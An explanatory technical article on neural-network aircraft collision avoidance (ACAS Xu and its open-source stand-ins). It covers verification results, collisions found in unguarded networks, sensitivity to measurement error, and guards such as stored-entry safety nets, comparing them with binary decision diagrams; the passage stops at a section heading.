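# Runtime monitors and shields for neural aircraft collision avoidance

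## What does a neural collision avoidance system do, and what can a guard change?

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, recommends a manoeuvre, called an advisory, to prevent it. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic controllers' instructions, and it mostly acts in the final minute before two aircraft would meet. The aircraft that receives the advisory is the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder. Engineers usually count a failure when the two come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which they call a near mid-air collision (NMAC). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that an NMAC is also a real collision below one in ten. The measure is convenient because engineers can count NMACs in a simulation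 without modelling the shape of either aircraft.

Over the past decade, researchers have proposed neural networks for choosing the advisory. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Because close outputs are not always good enough for collision avoidance, researchers add a guard, which consists of a monitor that checks each advisory and a fallback that replaces any advisory the monitor rejects. How much a guard can do depends on where the error starts.

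### From rules to a table

Airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their identity and altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay of its reply. Following a set of rules, it extends both flight paths in straight lines and can advise a climb or a descent if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below certain thresholds. The review by Katz and colleagues cites estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and follow its advice. The rules are hard to maintain because they interact, so a small change to one can shift the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Denser traffic has also brought many nuisance alerts.

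The developers of its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaced most of the rules with a table of scores. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Collisions carry a large penalty, and alerts and reversals of direction carry small ones. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision and scores every advisory in every state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update as

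$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward or penalty, $T$ is the probability of reaching the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. All the hard computation happens on the ground, so the aircraft carries only the finished lookup table. Engineers can improve the logic by loading a new table instead of rewriting rules.

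According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In large sets of simulated encounters, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 17% to 54% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS.

### One decision cycle

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, and most of the neural network research concerns its horizontal advisories. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models ACAS Xu as a loop that repeats every second.

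At the start of each cycle, the system uses transponder signals and sensors such as radar or cameras to determine the distance to the intruder, its bearing from the ownship's nose, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two values in the state are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, which helps the system avoid changing its advice every second.

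Next comes scoring. There are five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second. Because sensors are imperfect, the tracking software supplies several candidate states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$, and the system chooses the advisory with the best weighted score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\, Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

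(In some versions, lower scores are better, so the system chooses the lowest.) The system issues the chosen advisory, the ownship turns or holds its course, and a second later the cycle repeats with the new geometry. There may be time for only a few cycles. Clavière and colleagues consider an intruder first detected 8,000 feet away, with the ownship flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. If the two were flying head on, they would meet in about six seconds.

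### Compressing the table into networks

The table takes up too much memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a horizontal table of hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out by a factor of 180 still leaves 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. The researchers wanted something under 120 MB that would run on existing avionics, since certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. Memory is still limited, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports 512 MB for the latest variants of one flight management computer.

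So Julian and colleagues trained a network to imitate the table, taking in the state and outputting a score for each of the five advisories. Standard training, which minimises the average squared error, worked poorly because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, and a tiny error can swap them. They instead penalised the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% to 90–94%. The network took up 2.4 MB and disagreed with the table in about 2% of all states.

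It was also fifty times slower than a table lookup. The remedy was to split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one network has to run for any given state. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version had an NMAC probability of 1.451 in 10,000, nearly the same as the table's 1.472, but it reversed the direction of its advice slightly more often than the table did.

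Averages like these can overstate a network's accuracy, since in most states the right answer is to do nothing. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table gives clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of states where it calls for a turn. The tables in this comparison have nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, far more than the 2018 table, so the networks may have learned from somewhat different answers, which could explain some of the gap.

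In the same work, a binary decision diagram, which merges identical branches of a decision tree, reproduced every advisory exactly in 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, so a network may not be necessary. However, the diagram keeps only the winning advisory and discards the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores when there are several intruders, because it combines them to find the best overall advisory.

The 45-network set is a research prototype, not fielded equipment. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described it as an early prototype in *Reluplex*, which presents a method for proving properties of networks. It has long been used as a test problem, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes it. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six others on a single network each, for a total of 186 checks.

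Much of the research uses simpler stand-ins, because parts of ACAS X were not public. Julian and Kochenderfer released two open-source systems inspired by early versions of it:

- HCAS, the horizontal one, has the same five kinds of turn advisory and uses 40 networks. It fixes the speeds of both aircraft.
- VCAS, the vertical one, has nine advisories about climbing and descending and uses nine networks. Compression took it from 1.22 GB to 103 KB, and the networks kept the correct advisory 94.9% of the time. To simplify them, the designers removed the intruder's vertical rate as an input.

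Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS X state spaces are up to four orders of magnitude larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables. A guard's success on these smaller stand-ins is therefore evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence of how much memory or time it would need on the real system.

### Agents without a table

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called an agent, in a simulator instead of having it imitate a table. The agent receives rewards and penalties and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. According to *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), the attraction is that aircraft can learn to avoid conflicts directly from simulation, without complete knowledge of their surroundings.

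*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes an agent that advises each aircraft to speed up or slow down by 5 knots, or to hold its speed. The agent earns reward for staying near the desired speed, loses some when a conflict lies ahead, and loses 100 points for an NMAC. The setup assumes the reported positions and speeds are accurate. It leaves last-resort avoidance to TCAS or ACAS X, so the agent works one layer further out than ACAS Xu.

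A network that imitates a table has a reference answer for every state in the table, so an engineer can list the states in which it is wrong. An agent trained by reward has no such reference answers, so its guard has to judge an advisory by what would happen if the aircraft followed it. In their review, Katz and colleagues describe such learning techniques as often brittle, which is a reason to want a guard.

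### The general guard

Control engineers call this idea run-time assurance, and it predates its use with neural networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a human pilot instead of a network. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not have to determine why the pilot was flying badly. A guard can likewise treat the network as a black box, so engineers need not verify the guard again each time someone retrains the network.

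For collision avoidance, the parts fit together like this:

```
                 +--> network ----- advisory -------+
                 |       |                          |
                 |       v                          v
data source -----+--> monitor -- accept/reject --> switch --> aircraft
     ^           |                                  ^            |
     |           +--> fallback -- replacement ------+            |
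     |                                                           |
     +---------- new geometry, measured a second later ----------+
```

The data source stands for the sensors, the radio receivers and the software that turns their signals into a state. The monitor receives that state and the network's advisory. If the monitor accepts the advisory, the switch sends it to the aircraft; otherwise the switch sends the fallback's replacement. Real designs merge some of these boxes, and a fallback can be a single stored command that uses no data.

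The monitor has to check whether the aircraft can stay far enough apart, as well as whether they are far enough apart now. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that satisfy the safety rule now from the smaller set in which the controller can keep satisfying it. In their example, a wingman must stay 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At 31 metres the wingman obeys the rule, but may be closing too fast for any turn, climb or descent to prevent a violation. The monitor therefore needs a way to anticipate a violation while the controller can still prevent it, and its guarantee depends on how well its model of the aircraft matches the real ones.

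Three designs recur in the research. A safety net stores the correct table entries for states where the network is known to be wrong, and uses them in those states instead of the network's output. A look-ahead check simulates the manoeuvre a command would produce and, if needed, hands control to a backup while recovery is still possible. A shield permits only advisories after which the aircraft can still be kept safe.

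All three act on the advisory. They cannot make the ownship turn faster, control the intruder, or correct a measurement.

### Where errors enter

**The network can give wrong advice even when the state it receives is correct.** *Reluplex* (Katz et al.) reports an example from a check on one network. After a weak left advisory, and with a large vertical separation, the network was supposed to either continue the weak left or give clear of conflict. For at least one input it did neither, which contradicted the table. A guard is best placed to catch this kind of error, because the monitor has the true state and can compare the advice with it.

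**A bounded disturbance changes the advice.** Sensor noise or tampering, at the data source or on the line leading out of it, shifts the measurements by no more than a limit known in advance, but enough to change the network's advisory. Sensitivity varies between inputs. At one of the five inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, no disturbance of up to 0.025 in the network's input units could change the advisory, but one within 0.05 could. At another, no disturbance of up to 0.1 could change it. The monitor also receives disturbed data, but it can use the known limit to check whether the advisory would be safe in every state that the measurement might represent. The wider the limit, the more often this check will reject advice that was safe.

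**False data describe a situation that does not exist.** They also enter at the data source, but no assumed limit covers them. If the data report an intruder where there is none, the network may give the right advice for that intruder. A monitor that reads the same data will accept the advice, and a fallback that reads them will also steer around the nonexistent intruder. The aircraft can therefore make an unnecessary manoeuvre, possibly towards real traffic, even when every component after the data source works perfectly.

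Catching false data therefore takes a second, independent measurement, made before the line in the diagram branches. Conventional systems already make some of these checks. Many aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, and the review by Katz and colleagues notes that a collision avoidance system must confirm such a broadcast by interrogating the aircraft's transponder before relying on it. But that protection depends on how the system gets its data. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) notes that ACAS X also supports purely passive collision avoidance based on ADS-B.

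## How do unguarded networks fail, with correct data and with disturbed data?

The prototype ACAS Xu networks can steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision (NMAC) even when every measurement is exact and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) showed this five years after *Reluplex* made the same networks a standard test problem. It took that long partly because most research in between examined one output at a time.

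### Why proofs about single outputs fall short

An open-loop proof considers one network output at a time and shows that no input in a given set produces a forbidden output. For example, one of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. These checks have become much faster. The original ones took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* allows 116 seconds for each.

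Aircraft could still collide even if the network satisfies all ten properties, because the properties leave out how the aircraft moves. A turn may be the right kind of advice but come too late or go the wrong way. The network also runs again a second later and may change its advice, so a left turn followed by a right turn can cancel out even if each was acceptable when given. A proof of safety therefore has to be closed-loop, meaning that it covers the whole cycle of measurement, advisory and motion until the aircraft have passed each other.

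Single-output checks can still contribute to such a proof if someone first derives the right property from the motion of the aircraft. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out the region of states in which each advisory is safe. They simplified the boundaries of these regions so that Reluplex could check them, and found thousands of states in which their networks gave an unsafe advisory.

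Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, used a similar method to seek a guarantee with no time limit. They checked whether the VCAS networks always obey a rule for climbing and descending that earlier researchers had proved safe. If a network does, the proof covers it too. For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks they checked passed, the ones used when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other six each failed in thousands of separate regions of the input space. In one failure, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network reversed it to a descent that led to an NMAC six seconds later. The two networks that passed still gave unsafe advice in some encounters with climbing or descending intruders.

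### Working backwards from a collision

For ACAS Xu's turn advisories, Bak and Tran searched backward from collisions instead of starting from a rule. This leaves less to search, because an encounter can begin in far more ways than it can end in a collision.

Their assumptions favour the networks. The sensors make no errors, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft hold a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is the limit of the system's operating range. It ends in failure if they come within 500 feet horizontally when no time remains before they lose vertical separation. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at anything up to 1,200. The method then runs as follows:

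1. Divide all the collision states into small cells. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following. Under the assumed motion this calculation is exact.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which the networks would really have given that advisory.
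4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the trail leads back beyond 60,760 feet, it is a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

The rounding makes the method practical because it leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the networks on them without analysing their layers. But the calculation then describes a slightly different system, one that rounds its measurements before using them. Bak and Tran therefore replayed the collisions on the original networks without rounding. When the original networks avoided a collision, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and tried again. The replay can confirm that the original networks allow a collision, but a proof of safety from this method covers only the system that rounds.

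### Collisions with perfect data

The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed that the original networks had it too.

In one of the cases, a tail chase, the intruder comes up from behind. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks advise a turn back into it, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. Engineers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of NMACs in simulations with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure while causing collisions of its own.

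In another case, a slow ownship meets a fast intruder. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the two aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding an explicit "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre. The ownship does not seem to have been too slow to escape. Even at 100 feet per second, a strong turn held for 30 seconds carries an aircraft about 1,900 feet to the side of its old course, and the fastest intruder needs more than 45 seconds to cover 60,760 feet. Better advice was probably available, so a guard might have helped.

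A third case lasts 159 seconds and involves an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and its measured bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees although it has hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input is a strong candidate for the cause.

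Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at the same altitude and 150 million in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, all under the same ideal assumptions. About one in 88,000 encounters in the first set ended in a collision, and about one in 21 million in the second. No collision in the same-altitude simulations involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but Bak and Tran found one at 882 feet per second by working backwards. Earlier simulations of the prototype had included sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, so any collision in them could have come from the noise or from the networks. Because Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions, the collisions they found can only have come from the networks' advice.

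Their result does not show whether compression causes the bad advice, because they analysed the networks but not the lookup table that the networks compress. The table may give the same bad advice in some of these encounters, in which case a guard that restores the table's answer would not help.

### Where safety could still be proved

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the method checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no path to a collision. When they lowered the range to 950–1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and refining the grid revealed a real collision at 964 feet per second.

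This proof covers only the version that rounds, and it checks for an NMAC only once per second, when the system runs. Two fast aircraft meeting head on can close by more than 2,000 feet in a second, enough to cross the whole 1,000-foot width of the danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states it starts from.

Fixing the speeds can make the networks look safer than they are. Bak and Tran also ran their method with the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the values used in HCAS, and proved all 38,400 cells safe in about a minute. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues also proved ten equal-altitude encounters safe, with fixed speeds and limited uncertainty about the starting positions. They chose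 the ten to challenge verification tools and did not try to cover every encounter. Both results are consistent with the collisions, which occur at other combinations of speed and position.

Collisions are also more common when the intruder turns instead of flying straight as assumed. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million simulations for each type of intruder motion, varying the speeds and starting geometry. Collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder held a constant turn as when it flew straight. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable, since a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the ownship can always catch it.

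### Closed-loop results since 2022

Sheikhi and Bak proposed closed-loop tests for ACAS Xu, with variants that add position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. They thought full verification was beyond the tools of the time. Of the main competitions, VNN-COMP still checks only single outputs of the ACAS Xu networks, and its closed-loop counterpart does not include ACAS Xu among its 12 problems, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

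That competition includes a narrow test of VCAS. The intruder is about 130 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The vertical gap has to stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. When the pilot responds to each advisory with the middle permitted acceleration, the tools proved two of the four starting descent rates safe and found violations for the other two. With the worst permitted response, only the slowest descent passed. Sasaki and colleagues describe the year's results as essentially unchanged from 2025.

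The violations are weak evidence against the networks. None of them is a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. At the fastest descent, 28.5 feet per second, no network can pass the test, because under the competition's equations even the hardest permitted pull-up leaves a gap of less than 100 feet after two seconds.

Few researchers have checked neural controllers by working backwards, partly because the known techniques scale poorly. *The FaBRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents new algorithms for doing this, but they are designed for neural controllers in general. Bak and Tran's result therefore remains the broadest closed-loop analysis of the prototype described here.

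### How much measurement error leads to a collision

All of these failures occurred with correct data. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, measured how much error it takes to bring the ACAS Xu networks to a collision that they would otherwise avoid. In their model the aircraft move according to the true state $x_i$, but the network receives that state plus an error $\delta_i$:

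$$x_{i+1} = h\big(x_i,\; N(x_i + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ gives the advisory and $h$ moves both aircraft forward by one step. To put different measurements on one scale, Krish and colleagues divide each error by the range of values that the measurement can take. The size of the error at one step, $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty$, is the largest of these fractions. The disturbance of a whole encounter is the largest error at any step, and the minimum disturbance is the smallest value for which an encounter can still end in a collision:

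$$\Delta^* = \min_{\text{encounters ending in an NMAC}} \;\max_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty$$

A disturbance of 1% means that a measurement may be wrong at every step, but never by more than 1% of its range. The definition does not distinguish sensor noise from tampering, so it can be used to measure the networks' robustness to both. Krish and colleagues held the speeds of both aircraft fixed and applied errors only to the measurements of position and heading.

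The smallest disturbance found to make ACAS Xu fail was 0.63%, which is a little over 2 degrees of a full circle or about 380 feet of the 60,760-foot operating range. These percentages are hard to compare between systems because they depend on the range. In another test, a wingman rejoining a lead aircraft came too close only when the disturbance reached 7.1%, but in that system 7.1% was less than 100 feet.

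For a single collision state, the method guarantees that no disturbance smaller than the one it finds can lead there from a safe start, to within a tolerance of 0.01% of the range. It can also work forwards from a single starting state, in which case the guarantee holds up to a chosen length of encounter. But Krish and colleagues could only sample the infinitely many collision states, and one of the two sampling methods they compared tended to miss the 0.63% case and settle on 0.65%. The true minimum over all collisions could be lower than 0.63%, so an engineer cannot treat a sensor error of 0.6% as safe.

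In most of the harmful ACAS Xu encounters, the measurements also had to be wrong at more than 75% of the steps, and a single wrong step was never enough. This makes sense because the system takes new measurements every second, so correct data at the next step can give the network a chance to undo a bad turn. The result does not rule out harm from fewer but larger errors, or even from a single one, because Krish and colleagues searched for encounters in which the largest error was as small as possible and did not try to minimise the number of errors.

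The networks in these two studies received a single state and treated it as exact. The full ACAS X uses several weighted candidate states, so it might respond differently. The weighting could reduce the effect of random noise, but it would probably help less against an error that shifts all the candidate states in the same direction for most of an encounter.

Neither Bak and Tran nor Krish and colleagues included a guard, so the collisions and the 0.63% figure apply only to unguarded networks. If a monitor rejected even one of the advisories leading to a collision, the aircraft would fly a different path from then on. A guarded system would therefore need its own measurement, with the errors also applied to the monitor's data wherever the monitor and the network share a source.

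## How can stored table entries correct a network's mistakes?

A safety net stores the lookup table's answer for every state the network gets wrong, so the aircraft can carry the network and these answers instead of the whole table.

### Building the store and using it

Engineers build the safety net on the ground, after training:

1. They run the finished network on every state in the table.
2. They compare each advisory with the table's.
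3. Wherever the two differ, they store the state and the table's advisory.

In flight, a check module looks for the current state in the store before the network runs. If the state is there, the system issues the stored advisory; otherwise, it runs the network and issues the network's advisory unchanged.

The check module is the monitor and the store is the fallback. Unlike most monitors, this one doesn't examine the network's advisory, because that advisory was already compared with the table on the ground. This method can correct even a poor network, but the store must then be larger, and in the worst case it holds the whole table.

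However, the stored entries fit only one network. Retraining changes which states the network gets wrong, so engineers have to repeat the comparison. Rewriting the network as avionics software can also change an advisory. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), a set of slides on certifying machine learning for aircraft, describes generated code whose outputs match the trained network's to about one millionth. If the two best scores are closer than that, the advisory could still change, so it is safest to run the comparison on the code that will fly.

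### Proving agreement over whole regions

The table lists only certain distances, angles and speeds, but real aircraft can be anywhere in between. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore divided the state space into boxes whose edges are neighbouring table values. For each box $b$ they tried to prove that

$$D_{\text{network}}(b) \subseteq D_{\text{table}}(b)$$

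where $D(b)$ is the set of advisories that the network or the table can give anywhere in the box. If the table gives weak left at every corner, the network must give weak left throughout. If the proof fails, the box goes into the safety net, along with the table entries for it.

The table gives a single advisory in 87% of the boxes. The rest lie on a boundary between advisories, and there the condition is looser than exact agreement, because the network may give any advisory that the table gives at one of the corners. For example, if the table gives a strong left turn at some corners and a strong right at others, the network passes even if it gives a strong left at a point whose nearest corner is a strong right.

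A box contains infinitely many points, so testing points one by one cannot prove the condition. Damour and colleagues first used DeepPoly, which quickly calculates a set containing every output the network could produce for the box, and possibly some it could not. If every output in that set is acceptable, the box meets the condition. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and they checked the box with Reluplex or Planet, which are exact but much slower. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per design, and the exact tools took 48 to 63 hours. The boxes that were hard to verify were mainly those in which ACAS Xu calls for a turn.

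To keep the problem manageable, Damour and colleagues covered only horizontal advisories with no time left before loss of vertical separation, and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. That left three variables and 304,000 boxes. They argued that these speeds are usually the worst case, since the table's decisions are similar when the aircraft fly slower. But the network may still reproduce those decisions less accurately at other speeds, and many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship.

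The list of failed boxes was small, at 974 kB for the prototype networks and about 4 kB for each of two new designs. Each box needs 24 bytes, enough for the coordinates of two opposite corners, so 974 kB holds about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the 304,000 total, while 4 kB holds only about 170. The 4 kB figure should be treated with some caution, because Christensen and colleagues give 162 kB and 39 kB for two designs from the same study, and the best network in Pagetti's slides still failed in about 18,000 boxes.

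Those slides, by a co-author of the 2021 study, also show what happens when the speeds vary. The table has 12 values, and so 11 intervals, for each of the two speeds, which multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. Checking the prototype networks would have taken more than a year. For a network labelled "adversarial", the check took 29 days and succeeded in 93.4% of the boxes. For another, apparently trained with a library that limits how steeply a network's output can change, it took three days and succeeded in 92.9%. The adversarial network still had about 2.4 million failed boxes. With five variables, the corners of each box take up 40 bytes, so listing those boxes would take about 97 MB, before adding any table entries. Julian and colleagues' original target for the whole system was 120 MB.

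### Checking every point on the grid

Christensen and colleagues returned to comparing individual states, using the open-source systems HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical). Since the size of the store depends on how well the network fits the table, they searched for the design with the smallest combined size of network and store. They varied the number of hidden layers from two to seven, the width of each layer from 25 to 200 nodes, and the activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers) among three options. They also trained networks to predict either all the scores or just the winning advisory. They trained each of the resulting 120 designs five times to reduce the effect of chance.

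Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Wider networks barely improved the typical result, and their results varied more between training runs. The simplest activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, worked better than two newer ones. Training networks to predict only the best advisory, rather than the scores, cut the share of states that had to be stored by at least a factor of ten, especially in small networks. Damour and colleagues had found that learning the scores worked better, but they tried predicting only the best advisory on just one wide network.

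The final safety nets look like this:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid states per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of states the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Average corrections stored per network | about 190 | about 90,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
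| Mean time per advisory on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

For HCAS, the number of corrections follows from the average coverage:

$$53{,}792 \times (1 - 0.9965) \approx 190$$

Across the 40 networks, that comes to about 7,500 corrections.

The run times are tiny compared with the one-second cycle of ACAS X. Most avionics are much slower than a workstation, but the cycle leaves them plenty of time. When Boniol and colleagues ran the prototype ACAS Xu networks on small embedded boards, without a safety net, the slowest board took about half a millisecond on average and 16 milliseconds at worst.

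The final VCAS average is worse than the HCAS average, which is puzzling because the typical VCAS network got a much smaller share of its states wrong in the design search. A few of the nine networks may be far less accurate than the others, but the study gives only the average. For HCAS, Christensen and colleagues suspect that the jump in the angles from +180 to −180 degrees causes errors, and they suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which change smoothly at that point. Bak and Tran thought the same jump could explain one of their collisions.

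### What happens between grid points

The 2026 comparison does not directly cover states between the grid points. Christensen and colleagues therefore round each measured state to the nearest grid point before consulting either the store or the network, so the combined system always gives the table's advisory for the rounded state. The 2021 method needs no rounding because its proof covers every point in a box, but near a boundary it allows more than one answer.

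Sources disagree on whether rounding departs from the original tables. Christensen and colleagues say it does, because those tables blend the scores of neighbouring entries. Julian and colleagues, however, describe a horizontal table that uses only the nearest entry, and Boniol and colleagues say the same of ACAS Xu. If the latter two are right, rounding adds no new error for the horizontal system, and the safety net would behave exactly like a table with the same grid, even between grid points.

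The grid can still be too coarse. In HCAS, the angles are 9 degrees apart, and around a distance of 10,000 feet the grid values are 2,000 feet apart. Rounding can therefore change the distance by up to 1,000 feet and the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which at 10,000 feet is a sideways shift of nearly 800 feet. Both maximum shifts exceed the 500-foot horizontal limit for an NMAC. An error of 4.5 degrees is 1.25% of a full circle, about twice the 0.63% disturbance with which Krish and colleagues brought the prototype networks to a collision. The comparison is loose because they chose the most harmful errors for a different system, but it is a reason to test the rounded system in closed loop. The check module also cannot catch larger errors in the data, accidental or deliberate, because it looks up whatever state it receives.

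Bak and Tran's backward search proves safety only for a system that rounds its inputs. A system with this safety net does round its inputs, which is an advantage because a proof on the same grid would apply to it directly. Christensen and colleagues compared the advisories only with the table and did not attempt such a closed-loop proof.

### Does the network save any memory?

Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, and report that the nets are smaller by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and a little over one for VCAS. But the full HCAS and VCAS tables are themselves much smaller than 4 GiB. If only the winning advisory matters, the fair comparison is with a plain list of advisories in grid order, which needs no coordinates and at most one byte per state. This list would take up about 2.1 MiB for HCAS (40 × 53,792 states),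 less than half the size of the HCAS safety net, and about 35 MiB for VCAS, less than a sixth of the size of the VCAS net.

Part of the problem is the file format, which uses about 280 bytes for each VCAS correction when 17 would be enough. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. Even then, the network would save little space compared with a well-packed list on a grid of this size.

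The full systems are a better test of compression. Covering their whole operating range with similar grid spacing would take about 1.2 billion states per network for ACAS Xu, roughly 10,000 times as many as for HCAS. ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, would take about 130 million, some 30 times as many as VCAS. A plain list of ACAS Xu advisories would need over a gigabyte per network, more than the 512 MB in current flight management computers. But the safety net would also grow. If coverage stayed at 99.65%, each network would leave about 4.2 million corrections. At 21 bytes each, that is 88 MB, or 3.5 GB for 40 networks. Tighter packing would reduce this, but a richer table would probably be harder to learn and so need more corrections. Christensen and colleagues also expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger.

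### An exact table without a network

In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues proposed replacing the network with binary decision diagrams that store the advisories. They write each ACAS Xu state as 30 binary digits. The diagram tests these digits one at a time, and each digit's value determines the next test, until only one advisory remains. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many sequences of tests end in the same way, and the diagram stores each shared ending only once.

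The diagrams are smaller when more of their endings match. Boniol and colleagues therefore numbered the table's values so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, and used a program to search for a good order in which to test the digits. For one table, reordering cut the diagram from about 902,000 tests to 484,000. They then converted the diagrams to C code and checked the code against every table entry.

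The diagrams take up less than 3 MB each and replace tables of 944 MB. Boniol and colleagues report that a network with its safety net needs at least 65 MB, a figure from a doctoral thesis that fixed one of the table's parameters. On the slowest embedded board, the diagram took 7 microseconds on average, about 70 times faster than the network. If the aircraft needs only the winning advisory, the diagram looks like the better choice because it is smaller, faster and exact.

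The argument for using a network is that it can provide the scores needed to handle several intruders, which the diagrams discard. Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. But the 2026 safety nets also discard them, because Christensen and colleagues trained the networks to give only the winning advisory. The networks that Damour and colleagues selected estimate scores, but their condition checks only which advisory wins. Small score errors that don't change the winning advisory for any single intruder could still change it when the system adds the scores together. None of the three designs guarantees the table's advice when there is more than one intruder.

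### Why agreement rates differ so much

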